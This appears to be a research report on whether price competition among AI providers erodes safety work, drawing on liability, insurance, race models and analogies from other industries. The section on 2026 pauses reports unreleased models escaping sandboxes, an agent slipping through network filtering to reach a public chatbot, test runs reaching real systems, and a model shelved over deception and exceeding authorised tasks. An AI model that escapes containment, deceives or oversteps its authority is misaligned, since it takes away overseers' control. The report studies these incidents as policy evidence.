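In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had embezzled money. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned that the output could be wrong and the journalist who received it hadn't believed it. Warnings would protect people less from an agent with access to a bank account, because the money could be gone before anyone could doubt the output.

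*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) deals more directly with deployers. A British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong information about fares and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The customer won about C$650 in damages. Few people would sue over such a sum, so a company could make the same mistake thousands of times and pay for only a handful.

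None of these cases involved an agent that took a series of actions with other software. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the main routes scholars have suggested for claims against developers are product liability and unjust enrichment, which makes a company give up profits it gained unfairly at others' expense. The paper also notes that there is no established doctrine for failures by autonomous agents. Deployers in the United States therefore can't predict their share of a loss with much confidence. Some will be more cautious as a result, while others will assume they won't have to pay.

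### What insurance does to caution

Full insurance at a fair premium would cost the accounting firm $3,000 a year without the check, or $2,000 with it if the insurer could verify it. The firm would then save $1,000 by spending $500 on the check. If the insurer couldn't verify the check, it would charge the same either way, and the firm would have no reason to pay for it. This loss of caution among insured people is called moral hazard.

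A judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure itself. A firm with $30,000 of assets and no insurance has an expected loss of only $900 a year, so $2,100 of the $3,000 premium would pay for harm it would otherwise leave to its clients. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. The requirement may also keep out small firms whose work is worth the risk.

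Some insurers are moving away from covering AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and property damage. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI that includes any trained system able to create "content or responses", which would include most agents. A presenter in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* warns that similar wording could exclude any loss in which AI played a role.

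The exclusions are optional, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that cyber, property and professional policies may still cover some AI losses. According to Insurance News, the 2026 renewals will give the first real indication of how widely insurers use the exclusions.

Accounts of how insurers treat AI differ partly because they describe different kinds of insurance. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers more often exclude AI than expressly cover it. But Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), based partly on interviews with eight executives, reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying their wording. That wording doesn't fit agents well. If a company gives an agent network access to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits one and exposes private data, there is no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access.

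*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that these exclusions discourage companies from using AI. They probably discourage wealthy companies most, because a company with a lot to lose will be more careful without insurance, while a firm with $30,000 already ignores most of the harm it could cause.

### Do safer deployers pay less?

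Several companies now sell insurance made for agents. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a policy for small firms, which are the most likely to be judgment-proof. *Redberry launches liability insurance for AI agents* (Business Quarter, 2026) describes a policy launched in December whose premium depends on the assessed risk of each deployment, so in principle a deployer that adds backups or human approval should pay less. But it isn't clear which safeguards lower the premium or by how much. In the accounting example, a discount of less than $500 for the check wouldn't persuade an insured firm to pay for it.

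Other insurers want to build safeguards into their insurance products. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the startup Harbor plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. This would solve the problem of unobserved care, at least for the safeguards Harbor runs itself. Another startup, AIUC, has raised $40 million for an insurance-backed standard for agents' security and reliability. Part of the company's reasoning, according to Neely's short commentary *AIUC $40m* (2026), is that a $20 coding agent could do $200 million of damage. An accurate premium would reflect that potential damage even if the agent itself were cheap.

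Insurers don't yet have enough claims data to calculate such premiums. By the statistical standard used earlier for accident studies, an insurer would need a year of claims from about 3,800 similar deployments with the check and as many without it to tell a 3 per cent yearly accident rate from a 2 per cent one. The models would have changed by then. Insurers therefore have to rely on inspections, tests and judgement, which can become a formality.

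*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm overall. Insurers can require safeguards, monitor customers, make them pay part of each loss and refuse claims after gross negligence. Insurance makes companies safer only if these measures outweigh moral hazard. Although Trout works for the AI underwriting company AIUC, the article also sets out the case against insurers, who have sometimes underpriced risk to win market share. If that happened with agents, cheap insurance could encourage careless deployment more directly than cheap tokens do, because it would reduce what companies pay when an agent causes harm.

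### Reputation and professional duties

Deployers may be cautious even without a strong threat of lawsuits. For instance, clients would leave an accounting firm that filed their returns wrongly. In the example, the check becomes worthwhile if an accident would also cost the firm at least $20,000 in future profit. The firm would lose that much if ten clients left who would each have brought in $1,000 of profit a year for two years. Trout argues that insurers add less when products harm their own buyers, because the market already gives sellers a reason to take care.

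Banks and doctors have further duties that don't depend on the price of AI. Banks answer to financial supervisors, and doctors can lose their licences. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan blocks agents that use its customers' login details, which is cautious even if it mainly protects the bank. Existing duties may explain some of the human approval that Pan and colleagues found in systems for outside customers, but so could unreliable models.

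Concern for reputation restrains companies only if people find out about the harm and can take their business elsewhere. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses treatment may never learn that an agent was involved, and someone whose data leaks may never have chosen the company that held it. Most AI-specific regulation does not yet make up for this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary.

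These pressures are probably weakest for a small software company whose agent works inside a hospital or a bank. The company may have few assets and no licence to lose, and the patients or account holders may never have heard of it. How careful it is then depends largely on what the hospital or bank requires in the contract, such as liability insurance and a full record of the agent's actions.

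## Does competition between AI providers weaken their safety work?

Competition to build the most capable AI gives providers a reason to cut safety work, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened safety commitments. There is little evidence that price competition has the same effect. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its strongest models and shelved a major release while it was cutting prices. Theoretical models give conflicting results, mainly because some assume customers will pay for safety and others leave customers out.

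### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its project has an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

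A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if the winner causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, and one of *n* teams considers lowering its safety level *s* by 0.01. That raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s × e* to the team. The cut also makes a disaster 1 percentage point more likely if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

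*s × e / µ = 1 / n*, so *s = µ / (e × n)*, up to a maximum of 1

Teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals, because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. A team with one equal rival bears the extra risk from its own carelessness half the time, since that is how often it wins. With four equal rivals, it bears that risk only a fifth of the time, but cutting safety still improves its chance of winning by just as much.

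The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ set to 1.

| Enmity | Teams | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's skill | If each team knows only its own | If everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safest when nobody knows how skilled any team is. If everybody knows everyone's skill, the leading team cuts safety to stay ahead of a close rival, and it cuts more when its lead is smaller. But when enmity between teams is low, full knowledge can still be safer than each team knowing only its own skill, as the last two rows show.

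Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters far more than cutting corners, only the least skilled teams take risks, and they are less likely to win against more competitors. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

The race model's result assumes that there is only one prize and that precautions always slow a team down. Neither assumption fits the market for agents well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share most of the business market, so the company in second place still earns money. In the model, that would mean low enmity, where a team loses little if a rival wins, and safer choices. The model also leaves out prices and customers who could leave after an accident, so it can't show what a price war would do.

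Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning to a model of three labs. Each lab divides its computing power between customers and research while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

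Gan takes the 18-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than deriving it from the labs' competition. Gan then calculates how strongly speed must affect the labs' chances of winning for them to race that fast. This calculation isn't evidence that labs are in such a race. Income from customers also doesn't affect the labs' payoff, so the model covers only rivalry over capability.

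*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied people playing a simplified AI race. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also reacted to their opponents' most recent moves. If companies behave similarly, providers that are behind will be the most tempted to neglect safety. But companies may behave differently because, unlike the players, they have customers and reputations to lose and regulators to answer to.

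### When customers pay for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, puts customers at the centre. One provider sells access to its AI to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to deal with bookings. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses business or pays a fine, so agencies will pay more for a safer one. The model has four stages:

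1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting data for safety training.
2. It bargains with each deployer over the fee for access.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The deployers choose how much to sell, and compete for customers.

A deployer's cost for each sale is

*cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β*

where *n* is the provider's safety investment and *k* the deployer's own. The penalty for accidents is *b*, and *β* measures how quickly more training reduces them. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because the provider's general data helps a travel agency less than the agency's own.

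**Competing deployers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.** A deployer that has fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It gains from taking those customers, but the industry as a whole does not, because its rivals lose them. With five deployers selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cost saving worth $2.33 to one deployer is worth only $1 to the industry. If *β* is 0.5, each deployer's product gets about 76 per cent more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit.

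Deployers may still invest too little in safety, because industry profit leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Adding competitors can also reduce safety, because each deployer sells less and has less reason to pay for training. In the same example, going from two deployers to five cuts the safety training behind each product by 22 per cent.

**The provider may invest too little.** Its safety work makes every deployer's product safer, but it recovers only part of that value in fees. Suppose there are five deployers, the provider gets half the gain in each negotiation, its data costs a tenth as much as theirs, and *ρ* is 0.5. The provider would then buy about 155 units of safety data under Tsoy's formulas, although 624 would maximise everyone's combined profit.

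**The provider invests more in safety under subscription fees than under token fees.** With token fees, it would buy only 114 units in this example. A fee on each token raises the deployer's cost per sale, so the deployer sells less and loses customers to rivals. It then won't agree to pay as much in total, so the provider gets less of the value that its safety work creates.

Tsoy's "subscription" charges a fixed sum plus the serving cost of each token used, whereas extra use of a flat-rate plan is free up to its limit. This result therefore does not support cheap flat-rate plans.

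The provider's low investment in safety also doesn't necessarily make the final product less safe. As long as deployers add their own training, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out, and the industry pays more for the same level of safety. But in practice many deployers can't retrain a provider's AI, so the provider's safety training may be the only safety training it gets.

#### What happens with several providers

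Tsoy's main model has a single provider, so it doesn't directly show whether competition between providers weakens safety. In a sketch in the appendix, deployers who can threaten to switch providers negotiate lower fees, but the provider's safety investment stays the same. The threat changes how the two sides split the gain from using AI without changing the value of an extra unit of safety, so on this account a price war would not harm safety.

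The sketch seems to hold only if each provider keeps the same number of deployers. By Tsoy's formula, the provider in the example would cut its safety investment by about three quarters if it lost half its deployers, because fewer customers would be paying for the work. The appendix also reports that safety is generally lower when deployers use open-weight models, since no provider then invests on everyone's behalf.

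Tsoy's model has other limits. It covers ordinary errors, such as toxic output and unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that safety training never makes the AI less useful and that deployers know how safe the AI is when they negotiate. But Staufer and colleagues found that developers rarely publish internal safety results. If customers can't tell a safe agent from an unsafe one, they have little reason to pay extra for safety.

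### Fines, audits and subsidies

The table summarises what Tsoy finds about government measures, assuming perfect enforcement.

| Measure | Effect on safety investment | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger fines for accidents | Raises it | Lowers profits and may slow adoption |
| Minimum safety level for deployers | Raises it if the minimum exceeds what they already do | Deployers may give up on AI if it is too strict |
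| Audits that set a minimum for the provider | Raises the provider's share and never lowers the total | The provider may leave the market if it is too strict |
| Subsidy for deployers' safety work | Raises the total if they do some themselves | Costs public money |
| Subsidy for the provider's safety work | Raises the total only if deployers do none themselves | Costs public money |

Tsoy also finds that moving some of the deployers' existing liability to the provider would change only the fees. The provider would charge more to cover its new risk, and both sides would invest as before. This result depends on the two sides negotiating fees. A small firm that buys tokens from a published price list can't negotiate, so it may still matter whether the law holds the provider or the deployer responsible.

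*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that weak regulation can make AI less safe. Suppose a provider and a deployer split revenue equally, each unit of safety earns $1 in revenue, and each company's cost in dollars is the square of the units it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units, for a total of 0.5.

Suppose a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.4. The provider can then add no safety of its own, because the deployer has to reach 0.4 anyway to stay in business. The provider's profit rises from about 19 cents to 20 cents, the deployer's falls from 19 cents to 4 cents, and safety drops from 0.5 to 0.4. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires.

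Regulating both companies avoids the problem. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the deployer must raise that to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 25 cents. They couldn't rely on a voluntary agreement, because once the provider had done its part, the deployer would earn more by stopping at 0.75. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. OpenAI, for example, is asking the US Congress for mandatory safety requirements. A large provider might also want rules that it already meets and that smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

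Tsoy doesn't find this backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on shares before either invests, so a provider that invests less keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before bargaining, and a less safe AI earns a lower fee.

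### Commitments that providers loosened

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. Testers who have only days may miss dangerous behaviour that takes longer to find, even if part of the reduction is due to automation, since software can run many tests faster than people can.

The same month, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that the new version allowed the company to change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Under the framework, OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause shows that OpenAI expected pressure from less careful rivals,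 but not that it has given in to it.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited this decision in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Competition makes such a commitment hard to keep, because a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors. Gan notes that people inside the industry object to slowing down for this reason.

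Providers have also made new safety commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks. On 29 September 2026, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, they agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

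In Gan's model, audits like these could reduce risk but wouldn't slow the race. Gan starts by assuming a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Making every lab use a quarter of its computing for safety would lower that to about 54 per cent, while a common limit on research would lower it to about 4 per cent. These numbers depend heavily on the starting scenario, and are more useful for comparing the two policies than for estimating the danger.

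### Pauses during a price war

Competition doesn't always win out over caution. OpenAI has stopped work more than once in the middle of a price war. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. The framework that lets OpenAI respond to careless rivals also requires safeguards while a model with critical abilities is being developed. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security rules.

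Eleven days later, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Many jobs stayed on hold until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

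The September pause followed another escape. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September found a gap in the network's filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

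OpenAI was still cutting its prices in those weeks. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the pause applied only to internal research, and that ChatGPT and the developer service kept running. The pause therefore delayed OpenAI's work on its next models but probably reduced its immediate revenue very little. It may also have freed some chips for paying customers at a time when OpenAI said demand was outgrowing its capacity.

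Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger commercial sacrifice, because OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI behaves as its developers intend. The problems reportedly included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The day after that report, OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, and for several weeks it used this smaller model to compete on price while holding back its strongest. It released a later flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

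This is good evidence that a provider can put safety ahead of a release, but it doesn't show that OpenAI acted against its commercial interests. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its authority. As in Tsoy's model, a provider might hold back such an agent because customers would pay less for it.

OpenAI also spent more on safety while its prices were falling. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed during development, and that the company said it wouldn't pass the cost directly to customers. If research computing cost $1 billion (an illustrative figure), the monitoring would add $200 million.

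#### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic didn't join OpenAI's August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. But 北京商报 reports that Anthropic later moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams and suspended non-essential training. It had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached real systems outside the test.

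On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed escapes. Anthropic delayed the training even though it had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally nine months earlier.

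However, the delay may have little effect on the wider race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, December 2026). Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less protection than it would from a rule that bound every lab.

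Public warnings could also make a race worse. When OpenAI announced that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it helped others prepare but also showed competitors how far it had got. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem and finds that a warning can lead a rival to invest sooner, even though the warning confirms the danger. The most advanced labs have the most to lose if rivals speed up, so they withhold warnings more often. Paying labs to report would produce more warnings, but each one would be more likely to speed up a rival.

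Gan finds that sharing could have the opposite effect if labs published all their capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace they would choose together. With a warning, by contrast, rivals learn that they are behind but get no help catching up. What labs publish in practice usually falls between these two cases, because they release some findings late and keep others secret.

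### Price or capability?

A provider that cuts prices has less money to spend on safety, while one that is trying to release the best AI first has less time for testing. The table sorts the main episodes by which of these pressures seems to have been involved.

| Episode | Effect on safety work | Rivalry over capability | Rivalry over price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter testing at OpenAI, 2025 | Weaker | Likely cause, since shorter tests allow earlier releases | No sign of it |
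| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Weaker on paper | Explicit: a rival's release can trigger it | No sign of it |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026 | Weaker on paper | Likely cause | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Stronger | OpenAI gave up research time | OpenAI kept cutting prices |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Stronger | OpenAI gave up an earlier release | OpenAI kept cutting prices |
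| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Stronger | Anthropic gave up at least six weeks on one model | Came after Anthropic's own price cuts |

All three cases in which providers weakened their safety work came before the price cuts that began in July 2026, and all the pauses and delays came after. If price competition were the main threat to safety work, the order should have been reversed. But AI also became more dangerous over the same months, and a series of escapes gave providers new reasons to be careful, so the pattern doesn't show that price wars make providers safer.

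The table also probably makes providers look more cautious than they are, because companies usually announce pauses but have no reason to announce skipped tests. Outsiders may learn about those only from leaks or after an accident.

A price war could still weaken safety in a way these episodes would not show. Suppose a $50 million testing programme reduces a provider's chance of losing $2 billion in sales by 5 percentage points. If the provider keeps 60 cents of each dollar in sales, the programme saves it an expected $60 million, more than the programme costs. If price cuts reduce its margin to 40 cents, the expected saving falls to $40 million, less than the programme costs. Tsoy's sketch of competing providers leaves out this effect because it holds the number of customers each provider serves fixed. No provider has published enough about its safety budget to show whether this has happened.

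### The International AI Safety Report's judgement

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded in the *International AI Safety Report* that competition can force companies to choose between releasing products faster and investing in reducing risk. They warn that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. They add that governments may face a similar choice, because many consider AI economically and strategically important.

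This judgement rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. AI companies don't bear all the harm their products cause, and competition makes preventing it more expensive. Bengio and colleagues cite earlier research for these points but don't measure how competition has changed testing times or safety budgets. They also say there is limited evidence on how well companies' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

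Many other experts share the concern. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant expected market forces to push companies to release AI even when they knew that serious harm was likely. Another proposed that developers set up a jointly owned insurance company to police one another and set minimum standards. These comments reflect what specialists fear rather than what providers have been observed doing.

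Bengio and colleagues describe a trade-off between speed and safety, so their judgement supports a concern about competition over capability much more than one about low token prices. Their judgement also predates the pauses of 2026, which suggest that providers sometimes resist competitive pressure, at least after a frightening incident. Outsiders could tell how often providers give in only if providers published how many days they spend testing each release and how much of their computing goes to safety, before and after a rival's launch or price cut.

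## What happened to safety in other industries under price pressure?

Airlines, banks and other industries have decades of safety records that AI companies lack. Companies short of money tended to have more accidents. Cheap services and tougher competition had mixed effects on safety, depending on what the service replaced, who bore the harm and how well a regulator enforced a minimum standard.

### Cheap rides and traffic deaths

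Ride-hailing is the closest precedent for AI sold at a loss, because investors paid for Uber's cheap fares for years. *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) covers traffic deaths in 2,970 American cities and towns from 2001 to 2016. Ride-hailing reached 1,199 of them at different times, so the researchers could use difference in differences to compare places that had it with places that didn't yet. Deaths rose by about 3 per cent after the launch, with estimates from 1.8 to about 5 per cent depending on how the researchers adjusted for each city's earlier trend and defined its boundaries. Fatal accidents involving pedestrians and cyclists rose by about 2.5 per cent, so some of the harm fell on people who weren't using the service.

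Their main explanation is extra driving. In New York, a ride-hailing driver drove 8.6 miles for every 5.1 with a passenger, and the companies often paid drivers to stay on the road when there were few customers. In a survey of seven metropolitan areas, only 39 per cent of people said that without ride-hailing they would have driven, shared a car or taken a taxi. The others would have taken a train, walked, cycled or stayed at home.

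*Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and Davis, 2021) found the opposite. It estimated that Uber's 2019 level of activity cut alcohol-related traffic deaths by 6.1 per cent and all traffic deaths by 4 per cent, or 494 lives a year. Daytime deaths didn't change, which is what one would expect if Uber was replacing drunk drivers. The estimates are based on Uber's own monthly trip counts for each census tract, a neighbourhood of about 4,000 people. When Anderson and Davis used launch dates instead, they found no consistent effect on deaths. Launch dates are a cruder measure because they treat a city with a handful of Uber cars like one that is full of them, and they explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in trips. A later version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), puts the fall in traffic deaths at 5.4 per cent in areas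 where ride-hailing operates.

A rough calculation shows that ride-hailing could either raise or lower traffic deaths. Suppose each ride adds 8.6 miles of driving and removes about 2, because 39 per cent of riders would otherwise have made the 5.1-mile trip by car. Deaths then rise unless the drivers being replaced were at least 4.3 times as dangerous per mile as the Uber drivers. Marginal Revolution cites research that puts a drunk driver's risk at 13 times a sober driver's. If Uber drivers are as safe as other sober drivers, deaths fall when more than about 28 per cent of the drivers they replace would have been drunk, which is plausible late on a Saturday night but not on a Tuesday afternoon.

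In *Unsafe Uber?*, City Observatory doubts the increase that Barrios and colleagues found, partly because petrol prices fell sharply in 2014 and people everywhere drove more. Barrios and colleagues report that their result holds when they account for petrol prices. A better objection is that deaths rose no more on weekend nights, when ride-hailing is busy, than at other times. Fewer drunk drivers at those hours might explain this, but Barrios and colleagues found no fall in drunk-driving deaths.

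The trip counts make Anderson and Davis's result more convincing, although Uber's staff decided which data to release, and the data left out Lyft, New York and Seattle. If Anderson and Davis are right, a cheap new competitor improved safety because the alternative was so dangerous.

Neither study isolates the effect of price, because each launch brought convenience as well as low fares. Anderson and Davis cite an experiment in Cairo in which researchers gave randomly chosen Uber users discounts of 25 to 50 per cent for three months. The estimated price elasticity was about 8, compared with at most 1.1 in the AI studies. A discount can put many more cars on the road, but the experiment didn't measure accidents.

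The safety of a cheap agent likewise depends on what it replaces. An agent that checks invoices nobody used to check could prevent losses even if it misses half the errors, but one that replaced a careful pharmacist and missed half the prescription errors would endanger patients.

### Airlines with thin profits

A price war could also make a company less safe by leaving it less money for maintenance and training. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for this effect at 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) the year before, adjusting for differences such as flight length and the harsher conditions in Alaska. Because the margin came from the previous year, the cost of an accident couldn't explain the low profit.

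A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is imprecise because accidents are rare. But the effect was larger when Rose compared each airline only with its own past, so the explanation can't simply be that some airlines have managers who are good at both profit and safety.

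The effect seemed strongest at small airlines and was not clear at large ones. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets minimum safety standards, may supervise them more tightly.

In 1978 the US government began to let airlines compete freely on fares and routes. Accident risk did not rise afterwards. The FAA's standards stayed in force, and the accident rate for all airlines was falling by about 7 per cent a year, helped by better aircraft and air traffic control. One year of that progress changed the accident rate by about as much as the 7.6-point difference in margin did. Rapid improvement in AI models could hide the effect of financial pressure in the same way.

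Later research complicates the link between profit and safety. According to Brigham Young University, a study by its researcher Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 per cent gap between an airline's results and its profit goal went with a 7 per cent lower chance of an accident. Perhaps managers are most tempted to cut back on safety when a small saving would let them reach the goal, though Madsen doubts that they do so consciously. Stamolampros, in *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance*, finds that accidents and less serious incidents also vary with fuel prices and other economic conditions, probably through managers' decisions.

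A loss-making AI provider may not face the same pressure as a struggling airline. OpenAI's revenue fell far short of its costs in 2025, but investors kept funding it, and it spent more on safety the next year. A company that resells agents for a flat fee and can't cover its own bill from the provider is more like Rose's small airlines. It may have to choose between testing its product and paying its staff, and it has no equivalent of the FAA to set minimum safety standards.

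### Injuries at companies short of cash

Workplace injuries are much more common than plane crashes, so they provide a stronger test. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US government injury records from 25,380 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. They could compare injuries over time at the workplaces that appeared more than once. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, injuries rose by 5.6 per cent the following year. At an average workplace of 353 employees, that would be roughly one extra injury every 15 months.

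Debt might rise for reasons that also cause injuries, such as rapid growth. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent.
- In 2007, credit markets froze, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due in the following year.
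- Between 2002 and 2008, the price of oil rose from about $25 to over $130 a barrel, which gave oil producers more cash to spend on their other businesses.

Injuries tended to fall at companies that gained cash and rise at those that lost it. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow cut injuries by an estimated 8 to 12 per cent. The oil test is the weakest of the three because it covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. An earlier study found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, but it was small, and a company can become more dangerous without breaking a rule.

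Cohn and Wardlaw explain that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. Companies generally don't track this spending. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people. Under pressure to cut costs, managers had decided not to replace a worn valve, and investigators partly blamed that decision. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces also become more dangerous when a company breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders push it to save money.

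Spending on safeguards for agents is just as easy to cut. A deployer that dismisses half its reviewers saves their wages immediately, while the extra errors may take months to surface. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rose with a company's debt one and two years earlier, but not with its debt in the current year. A study of agents that stopped a few months after a price change could therefore miss most of the harm.

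The evidence on injuries is also much better than the evidence on agents, because the law requires employers to log injuries. Few deployers have to keep a similar record of their agents' errors.

### Banks with less to lose

A company that expects large future profits has a reason to avoid disasters that could put it out of business. The economist Michael Keeley applied this idea to American banks in 1990. A bank's charter, its licence to operate, is more valuable when the bank has few competitors. *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model of Bank Behaviour* explains that in Keeley's model, shareholders keep that value only if the bank stays solvent.

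Suppose a bank can make risky loans that have a 90 per cent chance of adding $10 million to its profit and a 10 per cent chance of ruining it. The expected gain is $9 million. If the bank's future profits are worth $150 million, the expected loss is $15 million, so it turns the loans down. If competition reduces those future profits to $50 million, the expected loss falls to $5 million and the loans become attractive. The calculation leaves out depositors' losses because government insurance covers them.

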